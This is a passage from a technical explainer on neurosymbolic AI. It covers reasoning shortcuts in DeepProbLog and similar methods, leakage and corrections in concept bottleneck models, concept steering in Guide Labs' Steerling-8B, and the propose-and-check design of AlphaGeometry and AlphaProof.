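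Abductive learning avoids the sum. It looks for the reading closest to the network's own that would produce the correct answer. If the network reads two 1s and the label is 3, the method changes one of them to a 2 and trains the network on the corrected pair. This often takes less computation, but Marconato and colleagues report that such methods get stuck more easily in poor solutions that no small change improves.

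### Logic Tensor Networks: rules as soft penalties

Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a degree of truth between 0 and 1. In the usual version, the degree of "A and B" is the product of the two degrees, and the degree of "not A" is 1 minus the degree of A. Training adjusts the network to make the rules as true as possible on the training examples.

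Van Krieken uses the example of a rule that a traffic light is never red and green at once. If the network gives "red" a degree of 0.6 and "green" 0.7, the rule's degree of truth is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58. Lowering "red" by a small amount raises the rule's degree of truth by 0.7 times that amount, while lowering "green" raises it by only 0.6 times. Training therefore lowers both, but it lowers "red" more because the network was less confident in it. This is sensible if the network was roughly right, but if the light was in fact red, the rule makes the mistake worse.

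Fuzzy logic also departs from ordinary logic when degrees of truth lie between 0 and 1. In ordinary logic, "A and A" means the same as "A", but if A has a degree of 0.5, multiplying the degrees gives 0.25. Two ways of writing the same rule can therefore train the network differently. Marconato and colleagues also note that for some rules the best fuzzy score does not correspond to any true solution.

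The Semantic Loss, a related method, also penalises broken rules but measures them with ordinary probabilities. The three methods differ in what they do once training is over:

| Method | Use of the rule when answering | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | calculates every answer through the rule | an answer that contradicts the rule has probability zero |
| Logic Tensor Networks | takes the most likely facts, then picks the answer that best satisfies the rule | none if those facts already break the rule |
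| Semantic Loss | none, because a network answers directly | none on new inputs |

Designers can also combine the approaches. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) places systems on a scale from networks with no stated requirements to networks that meet their requirements by design. Logic Tensor Networks, which use softened rules, fall in between, as do networks with extra layers that give forbidden outputs a probability of zero.

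DeepProbLog's guarantee, like the expense rule, does not cover misreadings. If the network reads a 3 and a 5 as two 4s, the answer is still 8 and no rule has been broken.

### Right answers from swapped digits

Such misreadings can also be systematic. Take pictures of the digits 0 and 1 and train a network with one rule, XOR, which gives 1 if the two digits differ and 0 if they are the same. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 gets all the answers right. Now reuse its digits in a program for AND, which gives 1 only if both digits are 1:

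| True digits | Digits reported | XOR from reported digits | Correct XOR | AND from reported digits | Correct AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **0** |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** |

Two of the four pairs are now wrong, although the AND rule is correct. This is a reasoning shortcut like those in module networks, but it arises even though no other module compensates for the mistake. Swapping 0 and 1 in both inputs doesn't change the XOR answer, so you can't tell from the answers which is which.

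*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes a more dangerous case. A self-driving car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights always chooses correctly between stopping and going, even if the training data contain every combination of lights and pedestrians. If someone then installs the network in an ambulance and adds a rule allowing the ambulance to pass red lights in an emergency, it will drive on during an emergency even when there are people in the road.

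The new rule was readable and reasonable, but it didn't have the intended effect because "red light" no longer meant a red light. Formal checks have the same weakness. Engineers might prove that the car always stops when the network detects a pedestrian, but the proof doesn't help if the network classifies a pedestrian as something else.

The 2025 overview points out that shortcuts do no harm as long as people care only about the answers and keep the same rule. So shortcuts don't count against DeepProbLog as a way of building accurate classifiers. They become a problem when people rely on the reported facts to explain a decision or to reuse the network under another rule, and people build such systems for these purposes.

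### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues worked out when shortcuts exist by counting them. They call the facts that the network reports "concepts". Let g be the true concepts in a picture, such as the digits (0, 1), and let α(g) be the concepts that the network reports for them. The rule, written β, turns concepts into an answer. The network gets every training answer right if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data

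A network that reads everything correctly has α(g) = g and always passes this test. Any other α that passes is a shortcut, so the number of shortcuts is the number of maps that pass minus one.

XOR with two digits has four combinations, and a network that looks at both pictures together could report any of the four for each, which makes 4⁴ = 256 possible maps. A map passes if it sends (0, 0) and (1, 1) each to either of those two pairs, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) each to either of the other two. Each combination has two permitted outcomes, so 2⁴ = 16 maps pass, made up of one correct map and 15 shortcuts. In general, when the training data are complete, each group of M combinations with the same answer multiplies the number of passing maps by M^M. With three digits, four combinations share each answer, so there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ − 1 = 65,535 shortcuts.

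The count depends on four things. The rule determines which mistakes go unnoticed, and the training data determine how many combinations have to pass. The network's design limits which maps it can learn. The training objective can add conditions, for example by penalising wrong concepts directly.

If the system uses one network for both pictures and shows it each picture separately, the network has to treat a 0 the same way wherever it appears. Only one of the 15 shortcuts then remains, which is to read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. If the rule is also changed from XOR to addition, no shortcuts remain, because only two 0s add up to 0 and only two 1s add up to 2.

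These counts cover only networks that always report the same concepts for the same combination. If two such networks fit the data perfectly, infinitely many mixtures of them do too. Under some further conditions, which DeepProbLog meets, a count of zero means that any network that fits the answers perfectly must have learned the right concepts.

### How often networks learn shortcuts

Training may not find a shortcut even when one exists. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested how often it does by training DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks until they had 30 networks of each kind that fitted the answers almost perfectly. The training data contained every combination of concepts. On XOR with three digits, all the networks had learned a shortcut. On the addition of handwritten digits, the shortcut rates were 96.7 per cent for DeepProbLog, 82.9 per cent for the Semantic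 Loss and 100 per cent for Logic Tensor Networks.

When the researchers made the networks handle each digit separately, the rate fell to zero in every case. That helps explain the success of the 2018 addition experiment, which used a single-digit network from the start. The XOR result, however, depends on the number of digits. Swapping 0 and 1 in all three digits changes whether the number of 1s is odd, so the answers come out wrong and the mistake can be detected. With two digits, the swap would go unnoticed because the answers would still be correct.

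Separate reading also fails when the training data leave out too many combinations. In another test, the researchers trained on only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A sum of 12 can come from 4 and 8 or from 5 and 7, and no training pair mixed even and odd digits, so a network could exchange even digits for odd ones and still get every sum right. All three methods did badly. DeepProbLog almost never reported the right digit, with an F1 score (on a scale of 0 to 100) of 0.1 for its digits and 85.1 for its answers.

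The system that added correctly while misreading nearly every digit was doing a laboratory task, so the researchers also used BDD-OIA, a collection of real driving scenes. For each scene, the system had to judge 21 concepts, such as whether the road was clear, and use them to choose among actions such as moving forward, stopping and turning. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 for its actions but only 39.4 for its concepts. For some actions, it reported the same combination of concepts whatever was in the scene.

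### What the remedies achieve

An obvious remedy is to label some of the concepts. The researchers tried this on the even and odd digits, along with two additions that need no labels. One asked the system to redraw the picture from its concepts, so that it could not discard the differences between digits. The other rewarded the network for using all ten digits about equally often. The table gives the F1 score for the answers, then for the digits:

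| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Redrawing | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Equal use | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| Some labels | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Some labels and equal use | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| All of these | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

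No remedy was enough by itself. Labels alone did not help DeepProbLog, but they became very effective when it also had to use all the digits. The Semantic Loss improved least, probably because a separate part of its network predicts the answer and can make up for wrong concepts. The flexible count module had the same problem.

Redrawing doesn't rule out wrong concepts. In the XOR example, a network that swaps 0 and 1 keeps all the information about the picture, so another network can redraw it perfectly from the wrong names. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) demonstrates this with DeepProbLog on three-digit XOR, where the system learned to reconstruct its inputs but still had the wrong concepts.

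On the driving scenes, training with concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5, while its action score fell from 71.4 to 68.2. Rewarding equal use of the concepts, without labels, raised the concept score only to 48.1 but slightly improved the action score, to 72.1. A concept score of 60.5 is still poor, but shortcuts may not be the main reason. A network trained on the concept labels alone scored only 60.3, and many of the labels needed for left turns were wrong. People who want to correct the concepts by hand would have to start from these unreliable predictions.

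Training on several tasks at once worked best where it was possible. The researchers gave the systems three pairs of digits and asked for the sum, the product or both. DeepProbLog's digit score was 0.0 with sums alone and 37.6 with products alone, but 99.8 with both. The other two methods also rose above 98. A sum of 5 could come from 1 and 4 or from 2 and 3, but those pairs have different products, 4 and 6. Adding the second rule therefore let the systems learn the digits without anyone labelling them. This requires a second task that uses the same concepts and breaks the symmetry of the first. Adding a rule for whether two digits are equal would not help the XOR network, since that rule also treats 0 and 1 symmetrically.

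When the data cannot determine what a concept means, a system could at least report its uncertainty. For XOR, it could average a network that reads the digits correctly with one that swaps them. Each digit would then have a probability of 0.5 of being a 1, so people would know not to rely on the reading and that labelling a few examples would help. The 2025 overview discusses building such systems from ensembles (groups of separately trained networks).

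DeepProbLog cannot easily express this kind of doubt, because it treats the digits as independent. Suppose the true answer is 1. The average should give (0, 1) and (1, 0) a probability of 0.5 each. But if the program gives each digit a 0.5 probability of being 1, all four pairs get a probability of 0.25, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), and P(XOR = 1) falls to 0.5. Training on the right answers therefore pushes DeepProbLog to commit to one reading, even without evidence for it. An ensemble avoids the problem by letting each network commit to a reading and comparing the readings afterwards. This doesn't correct the wrong meanings, but it shows where a label would be worth paying for.

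### Checking a task before training

Researchers have recently tried to detect reasoning shortcuts before training a network. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the search for alternative readings as a constraint satisfaction problem, the kind that solvers handle, and traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. A quick test is to swap two concept values, such as 0 and 1 under XOR, and check whether all the answers stay right. If they do, there is a shortcut. According to the 2025 overview, a task where no such swap works may still be unsafe, since a shortcut may change more than two values at once.

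The overview also reports a stronger result by He and Li from 2025. In their analysis, answers alone are enough to learn the concepts if and only if exactly one reading satisfies all the constraints. If several do, even unlimited data cannot identify the right one, and the remaining error depends on how much those readings disagree. Collecting more examples of the same kind is therefore sometimes a waste of money, and a designer may be able to use a solver to find this out in advance.

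Even when a task has no shortcuts, a model may need to answer very accurately before its concepts become reliable. In earlier work summarised in the overview, Wang and colleagues studied a single network that reads k separate inputs, such as the digits in a sum. For suitable rules, the share of wrong concepts is at most proportional to the k-th root of the share of wrong answers. With two digits, if 1 per cent of answers are wrong, on the order of 10 per cent of digits could be wrong. The bound weakens as the number of digits grows.

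All this theory assumes that the stated concepts are enough to determine the answer. The tasks in rsbench, a 2024 collection for testing reasoning shortcuts, satisfy this assumption by design. On a real street, the right action may depend on something the concepts leave out.

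## Concept bottleneck models: correcting a network's intermediate judgements

A concept bottleneck model needs concept labels from the start, whereas DeepProbLog can learn without them and researchers added them only to prevent shortcuts. People draw up a list of concepts, such as "black wings" for birds or "bone spurs" for knee X-rays, and record which apply to each training picture. One network learns to predict the concepts from the picture, and a second part learns to predict the answer from the concepts alone. Researchers had tried this by 2009, but ordinary networks soon became more accurate. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the idea with modern networks and tested whether correcting a predicted concept would improve the answer.

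### From picture to concepts to answer

If x is the picture and y the answer, the model computes

y = f(g(x))

Here g is a large image network that outputs a score for each concept, and f turns those scores into an answer. In the bird model, f is a single layer of weights, and in the X-ray model it is a small three-layer network. The list of concepts is called the bottleneck because f never receives the image, so all the information it uses has to pass through that list.

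Suppose f calculates arthritis severity as 0.5 × bone spurs + 0.7 × joint narrowing (the weights are invented). If g scores the spurs as 2 and the narrowing as 1, the severity is 1.7. A radiologist then notices that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and overwrites the 2 with a 0. The program runs f again, and the severity falls to 0.7.

A correction like this steers only one answer. Overwriting a concept leaves f and g unchanged, so g may make the same mistake on the next X-ray. Raising the expense limit to 100 euros, by contrast, changed the treatment of every later claim. Corrections are still a good test of faithfulness. If f uses the score as a measure of bone spurs, replacing a wrong value with the right one should usually improve the answer.

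### Three ways to train the two parts

In independent training, engineers train g to predict the concepts from the pictures, and f to predict the answers from the true concepts that people recorded. The two parts work together only afterwards. In sequential training, engineers train g first and then train f on g's predictions, so that f can adapt to g's usual mistakes. In joint training, they adjust both parts at once to reduce

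error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

The number λ sets how much weight training gives to predicting the concepts correctly. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer is labelled with concept names but not trained to match them. A very large λ gives much the same result as sequential training. At values in between, training can shift the concept scores away from their stated meanings if this improves f's predictions enough to outweigh the added concept error.

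### Birds and knees in 2020

Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays, for which radiologists had graded ten features such as bone spurs, and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no attributes. The X-ray models predicted severity on a scale from 0 to 3. The table gives their typical error in grades (the root mean square) and the share of birds that the other models assigned to the wrong species:

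| Model | Knee error (grades) | Wrong species (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent training | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Sequential training | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Joint training | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5 |
| Ordinary network that also predicts concepts | 0.425 | 16.2 |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck didn't make predictions worse, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. On the birds, even the jointly trained model was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network. The loss seems to come from making the answer depend on the predicted concepts rather than from the concept labels, because an ordinary network improved when it had to predict the concepts as a side task (last row). But correcting a concept in that network can't change the answer, because the answer doesn't depend on the predicted concepts.

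The bottleneck helped when the backgrounds changed. The researchers pasted birds of each species onto their own kind of background for training and swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network got 62.7 per cent of the test birds wrong and the joint model 48.2 per cent. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so g was trained on each attribute against many backgrounds. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and don't expect every list of concepts to have the same benefit.

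### Corrections from an expert who is never wrong

In the correction experiments, a program, rather than a radiologist or birdwatcher, replaced g's concept predictions with the true values from the dataset.

On the X-rays, the program replaced concepts in a fixed order that the researchers had chosen using separate data. Replacing two concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. On the birds, it replaced related attributes together, such as everything about wing colour, in random order. It had to replace several groups before the error fell much, partly because many groups were probably irrelevant to the bird in question.

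The independent X-ray model was slightly worse than the others before any corrections, but the best once the program had replaced all ten concepts. Its f had learned from true concepts, so it handled those best. Correction made a joint model with λ = 0.01 slightly worse. Corrections on the X-rays also helped less when f had a single layer of weights, although that model was about as accurate before correction as one with more layers. The researchers could not explain why. A designer therefore can't assume that corrections will work just because a model is accurate, even on the concepts.

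The bird results are also optimistic because of how the researchers cleaned the labels. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they marked every crow as having black wings. Correcting the labels for one photograph therefore partly revealed the species, which the model was trying to identify. Real experts would supply only what they could see, and would sometimes be wrong. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026), a review of the wider field covering 273 studies that use symbols to explain or constrain neural networks, found few experiments with human participants.

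### How a score can carry more than its name

Corrections can also fail because of leakage. Suppose a model has to tell crows from grackles, two equally common birds with black wings, and its only concept is "black wings". The true value is "yes" for every bird, so a model that used only that value would be right half the time. But g outputs a number between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as "yes". Joint training can lead g to output 0.9 for crows and 0.6 for grackles, while f learns to answer "crow" above 0.75 and "grackle" below it. The model now gets every concept and every species right. Someone reading the scores would probably think the model was just less certain about the grackles' wings.

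An expert looks at a grackle, sees that its wings are black and replaces the model's prediction of 0.6 for black wings with a 1. This confirms what the model had already predicted, but it changes the answer from "grackle", which was correct, to "crow".

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines this kind of leakage by comparing how much the score and the true concept each reveal about the answer:

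I(score; answer) > I(true concept; answer)

I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the example, the score distinguishes two equally likely species, so it carries one bit of information about the species, while the true concept carries zero bits. A score can also leak information about a different concept. Real scores take many values, so researchers can only estimate these amounts or use indirect tests.

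In one such test, Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) mapped which parts of a picture affected each concept score. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, the test showed that a network can predict a concept accurately while relying on features that don't belong to it. Accuracy on the concepts therefore doesn't rule out leakage, just as it didn't for the grackles.

### Keeping the extra information out

The simplest remedy is to pass on only "yes" or "no". In the example, f would receive a 1 for both species and could no longer tell them apart. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that these "hard" models leak little and become accurate once someone corrects most of their concepts. But they start out far less accurate than the other models and improve much more slowly over the first few corrections, which are the ones a busy expert is most likely to make.

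A gentler remedy keeps the scores but adds a training penalty when a score carries information beyond its concept. Almudévar, Hernández Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual training makes each concept recoverable from its score but does nothing to keep other information out. Their models add that restriction. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* uses a similar penalty and reports that accuracy rose with every group of concepts corrected.

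None of this helps when the list of concepts is too short to determine the answer. If "black wings" is the only concept, a model without leakage can only guess between the crow and the grackle. Espinosa Zarlenga considers such incomplete lists normal, because labels are expensive and nobody knows in advance every concept a task will need.

### Letting it in through unnamed channels

Another option is a hybrid model, which passes the extra information from the picture to f through additional, unnamed channels. Koh and colleagues had already considered such channels and warned that they might also carry information about the named concepts, so correcting a concept would leave some of what f received about it unchanged.

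Espinosa Zarlenga tested the idea on the birds with only 22 concepts. A model without leakage identified the species correctly 47.6 per cent of the time, and a hybrid with 500 unnamed channels did so 73.3 per cent of the time. Both recognised the concepts about equally well. To keep corrections effective, the hybrid was also trained to reduce the error that f makes when given the true values of all 22 concepts. Without this term, some models with leakage hardly responded to corrections.

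The weights in f are further evidence that the named concepts kept much the same role in the hybrid, even though f could have relied on hundreds of other channels. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the hybrid and in the model without leakage. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same. Two models without leakage, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.5, while a hybrid trained without the extra term shared only 2.0 with the model without leakage.

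Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that some leakage is benign, since a short list of concepts gives only a partial explanation either way and the hybrid is far more accurate. That is a good argument for a birdwatcher who wants the right species and a way to give hints, but it is less convincing for an auditor. Without leakage, the listed concepts fully determine the model's answer, even when it is wrong. In the hybrid, two birds with identical concept scores can get different answers for reasons that no one can read.

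### When a few corrections make things worse

Training on fully corrected examples doesn't prepare a network for partial corrections, yet an expert with fifty concepts to check will rarely correct them all. Suppose the network adds one concept score to the output of one unnamed channel, and the answer should be 1. The network wrongly scores the concept 0, but through training the unnamed channel has come to output 1 to compensate. If an expert changes the concept score to 1, the sum becomes 2. Errors in two concepts can also cancel out, in which case correcting only one of them makes the answer worse.

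In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues measured how often this happens. They drew up 80 lists of 50 bird concepts, trained hybrid models on each list and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. In models with no special training, correcting all 50 concepts increased the average error. Espinosa Zarlenga's extra term solved that problem, but in 91.2 per cent of the orders the average error was still higher at some stage than with no corrections.

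Verghese and colleagues then added a penalty for every correction that makes the answer worse:

penalty = max(0, error after the correction − error before it)

During training, the program picks a random set of concepts to correct, adds one more and applies the penalty if the error rises. This reduced the share of orders with a harmful stage to 51.4 per cent. It also reduced the average worst rise in error by 93 per cent, so most of the remaining harm was slight. Accuracy stayed close to 78 per cent throughout, although the concept predictions were a little less accurate than without either addition. The errors are averages over many photographs, so they don't show how often a correction spoils the answer for a particular bird.

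The harm tended to be greater when the list of concepts explained less of the answer. Hybrid models are meant for incomplete lists, so corrections are least dependable when people have the most reason to use these models. Verghese and colleagues took their corrections from the dataset and applied them in random order. An expert who started with the most doubtful concepts might do better or worse.

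### A language model with built-in concepts

Birdwatchers and radiologists already had lists of relevant concepts, but nobody had such a list for language models, which write about almost anything. In 2025, Sun and colleagues used ChatGPT to define concepts for narrow tasks such as sorting news into world, sport, business and technology.

The company Guide Labs attempted a general version and released a model with eight billion parameters in February 2026. In its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company claimed that people could trace any word the model produced to concepts, the prompt and training data, and could strengthen or suppress concepts without retraining. Its June technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes how the model works.

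Just before a language model chooses a word, it has computed a vector h that summarises the text so far. Steerling splits this vector into three parts:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The model multiplies each concept's vector by a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the concept is present. The last layer only multiplies and adds, so the score of each possible word is exactly the sum of what the concepts and the remainder contribute. In one example, a user asked whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the largest contribution listed for part of the model's reply came from "Risk and Danger", followed by "Investing and Capital Markets".

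This bottleneck is much looser than the one for birds. The remainder is whatever the concepts don't capture, so the three parts always add up to the original vector and no information is blocked. Guide Labs randomly drops the remainder during training to discourage the model from relying on it. To limit leakage, Guide Labs also replaces the model's named concepts with the labelled ones, always at first and then less often.

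The unnamed concepts greatly outnumber the named ones. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands of concepts that the company had not trained the model to learn, including British spelling and broken text encoding. People have to work out what these concepts mean after training, as they would with an ordinary network. Guide Labs also measures how much of each prediction passes through the model's concepts, but this figure counts named and unnamed concepts together, so a high value doesn't mean that a person can read most of the reasons for a prediction.

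Guide Labs reports that the model came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In the company's smaller experiments, adding the concepts reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with more training. If others confirm this, it would answer one of the main objections to readable designs.

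### What happens when someone suppresses a concept

Steering Steerling differs from correcting a network's judgement about a bone spur. To strengthen a concept, the program adds the concept's vector to the model's internal state at several layers, before the model computes its concept scores. The later layers process the altered state, so other concepts can change too. The list of contributions is exact for the final step, but a user can't predict from it everything that steering will do.

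To suppress a concept, the program pushes the internal state in the opposite direction and lowers the scores of words associated with the concept. When Guide Labs used simple subtraction to suppress a concept for publishing, words such as "ISBN" and "Penguin" became less likely, but "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely because their vectors happened to point the other way. The company now only lowers scores in this last step. This prevents such increases, but it also makes suppression partly a word filter, so if publishing words disappear from the output, that is weak evidence that the idea no longer influences what the model writes.

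In Guide Labs' best-known demonstration, from *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), a prompt leads the model to write instructions for explosive devices. The company identifies the concepts behind the output and suppresses them. This shows the method can work on a chosen example, but a safety claim would also need tests on reworded requests and on harmless questions about the same subject.

The claim about training data was more modest in June than in February. The technical report says that the model retrieves passages similar to its output, but not that those passages caused the output.

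### Do machine-written concepts mean what they say?

Koh and colleagues relied on labels from people, but people could not label more than a trillion words of text, so Guide Labs had a language model attach short tags to 44 million passages. Software grouped the 14 million distinct tags by similarity, and the same language model discarded incoherent groups and named the rest. Merging duplicates left 33,732 concepts. The company then trained a smaller network to apply these concepts to the whole training text.

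Guide Labs showed nine participants the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts and asked whether the words formed a recognisable idea. Participants said yes in 55 per cent of their responses and judged the words incoherent in 17 per cent. In a second test, eight people rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, names written by a language model averaged 3.98, names written by other participants 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts 2.72.

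A good name is of little use if the labelling network attaches it to the wrong passages. Guide Labs had a language model rate how strongly each concept was present in a passage, again from 1 to 5, with 2 meaning minimally present. The network's labels on new text averaged 2.94, compared with 3.50 for the concepts derived from the original tags. Steerling learned from the network's labels, so many of its concepts may be only loosely related to the passages it learned them from.

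Guide Labs checks the finished model in two ways. It compares the model's concept scores with labels from the same labelling network, and it asks a language model whether the words that each concept promotes fit its name. If the labelling network consistently confused two topics, Steerling would learn the confusion and still score well on the first check. The second check might catch the mistake, since the promoted words would look wrong, but only for concepts with a distinctive vocabulary.

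In a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B*, an outside reader raised the related objection that training a model to match labelled concepts might make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no real effect on its decisions. The design partly answers this, because the concepts' contributions are among the numbers that determine the next word. But it doesn't guarantee that a contribution contains only what the concept's name describes. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender. Its effect on each word would be calculated correctly, but its name would still be misleading.

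Outsiders can look for such cases in the released model. But Guide Labs did not include the training code, so outsiders can't easily retrain the model with different labels or penalties to find out which parts of the design prevent leakage.

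## AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof: a network proposes, a checker decides

A program can check whether each step of a mathematical proof follows from the steps before it, but no program can check whether Steerling's "sports" concept contains only sports. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used this kind of proof checking in two systems, AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof. In both, a neural network proposes what to try, and a symbolic component determines what logically follows. A bad proposal wastes time but can't make a false proof pass. The laboratory tested both systems on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school pupils attempt six problems worth seven points each.

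### Adding a point to a triangle

Take a triangle ABC whose sides AB and AC are equally long. The task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, use an example like this to explain AlphaGeometry's loop:

1. The symbolic engine starts from AB = AC and derives everything its rules allow, but doesn't reach the conclusion.
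2. The network proposes a construction: let D be the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine runs again with two new facts, that BD = DC and that D lies on BC. The triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, because AB = AC, BD = DC and they share AD. The angle at B in one therefore equals the angle at C in the other. Since D lies on BC, these are the angles in the question.

If the engine had failed again, the network would have proposed another point. AlphaGeometry allows up to 16 rounds and keeps up to 512 alternative sets of constructions at a time.

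One part of the engine applies "if … then" rules, much like the rule for expense claims. Another does algebra on angles, ratios and lengths. For example, it derives b = d from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, because a + c equals both 2b and 2d. The engine usually finishes within seconds or minutes. But deduction alone can't introduce new objects, as the survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) notes, and there are infinitely many points to choose from.

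Trinh and colleagues had few human proofs in a form that a program could use, so they made their own training examples. They generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts and let the engine derive what followed. A second procedure traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. If a conclusion involves only points A, B and C but its derivation uses a point D, a solver would have had to add D. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 100 million theorems with proofs, and about 9 million of the proofs needed at least one added point.

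### Swapping the source of the proposals

For the main test, the researchers translated 30 IMO problems from 2000 onwards into AlphaGeometry's geometry language, which could express about three quarters of the contest's suitable problems. They then kept the engine and changed what supplied the extra points:

| System | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Geometric rules only | 7 |
| Geometric rules and algebra | 14 |
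| The same, with points from GPT-4 | 15 |
| The same, with points from hand-written heuristics | 18 |
| The same, with points from the trained network (AlphaGeometry) | 25 |

GPT-4 solved none of the problems when it had to write whole proofs by itself. The best earlier program solved ten by turning the geometry into polynomial equations, a method that doesn't produce readable proofs. AlphaGeometry's proofs are readable, though often long because their steps are so small. A coach of the United States team recommended full marks for its solutions to the 2000 and 2015 problems.

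The engine gave the same guarantee whichever proposer the researchers used, so the proposer can be replaced without affecting correctness. But the number of problems the system solves depends on how well the proposer suits the engine. Trinh and colleagues note that the best points to add depend on what the engine can derive. When they skipped the stage in which the network learned from the engine's own deductions, the system solved 21 problems instead of 25.

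The network can also be replaced with hand-written heuristics. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that they beat AlphaGeometry's network while running on ordinary processors. That system's engine is also about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

### How a proof works in Lean

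AlphaProof covers algebra, number theory and combinatorics, and it works in Lean, a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A user builds a proof with small commands called tactics. After each one, Lean displays what the user may assume and what remains to be proved. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, give this theorem as an example:

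∀ P Q, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P

The theorem states that if P and Q are both true, then so are Q and P. The first tactic, `intro P Q h`, takes any two statements P and Q and gives the name h to the assumption that both are true. The second tactic, `simp [h]`, uses h to prove the remaining goal, Q ∧ P ("Q and P"). The tactics assemble a complete record of the argument, and a part of Lean called the kernel checks that record.

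Harder proofs need a new object, just as the triangle proof needed D. A user can prove that there is always a prime number larger than n by defining p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. If p were no larger than n, it would divide both n! and n! + 1, so it would also divide 1, which is impossible. The definition of p is one of the tactics that Hubert and colleagues use to illustrate AlphaProof.

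### Searching for the next tactic

AlphaProof's network has three billion parameters. It receives the current assumptions and goals, and outputs some tactics to try and an estimate of how many steps remain. Lean runs each tactic, and the search drops any that fail. The successful ones lead to new goals, which form a branching tree. To choose a branch, the search gives each tactic a score, which in simplified form is:

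score = value + c × preference × √(all tries at this point) / (tries of this tactic + 1)

The value is higher when fewer steps seem to remain, the preference is the probability the network assigned to the tactic, and c sets how much weight the search gives to less-tried tactics. Suppose c is 1 and the search has tried one tactic 15 times and another once. If the network's preferences are 0.6 and 0.3, the second term is 0.6 × 4/16 = 0.15 for the first tactic and 0.3 × 4/2 = 0.6 for the other. The search tries the less-tried tactic next unless its value is at least 0.45 lower. When a tactic splits a goal into several that must all be proved, the search favours the one that seems hardest.

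### Learning from what Lean accepts

The network first learned from code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 proof steps in Mathlib, Lean's library of human-written mathematics. It needed far more practice problems than people had written in Lean, so Google DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini language model to translate ordinary mathematical statements into Lean, a process called formalisation. The model turned about one million problems into some 80 million formal ones, many of them different translations of the same problem.

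Lean experts judged 60 per cent of the translator's output correct on 50 representative IMO problems, and only a third in combinatorics. These errors mattered little for training, because a mistranslated problem still gave AlphaProof a statement to prove or disprove. AlphaProof chose at random which to attempt, learned from every proof or disproof that Lean accepted, and discarded failed attempts.

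This removes a weakness of module networks, which could reach the right answer through a step that didn't do its stated job. AlphaProof gets no credit for a proof with an invalid step, because Lean checks the steps as well as the conclusion. Lean has one built-in gap, a placeholder called "sorry" that lets people leave part of a proof for later, so the researchers rejected any tactic that used it.

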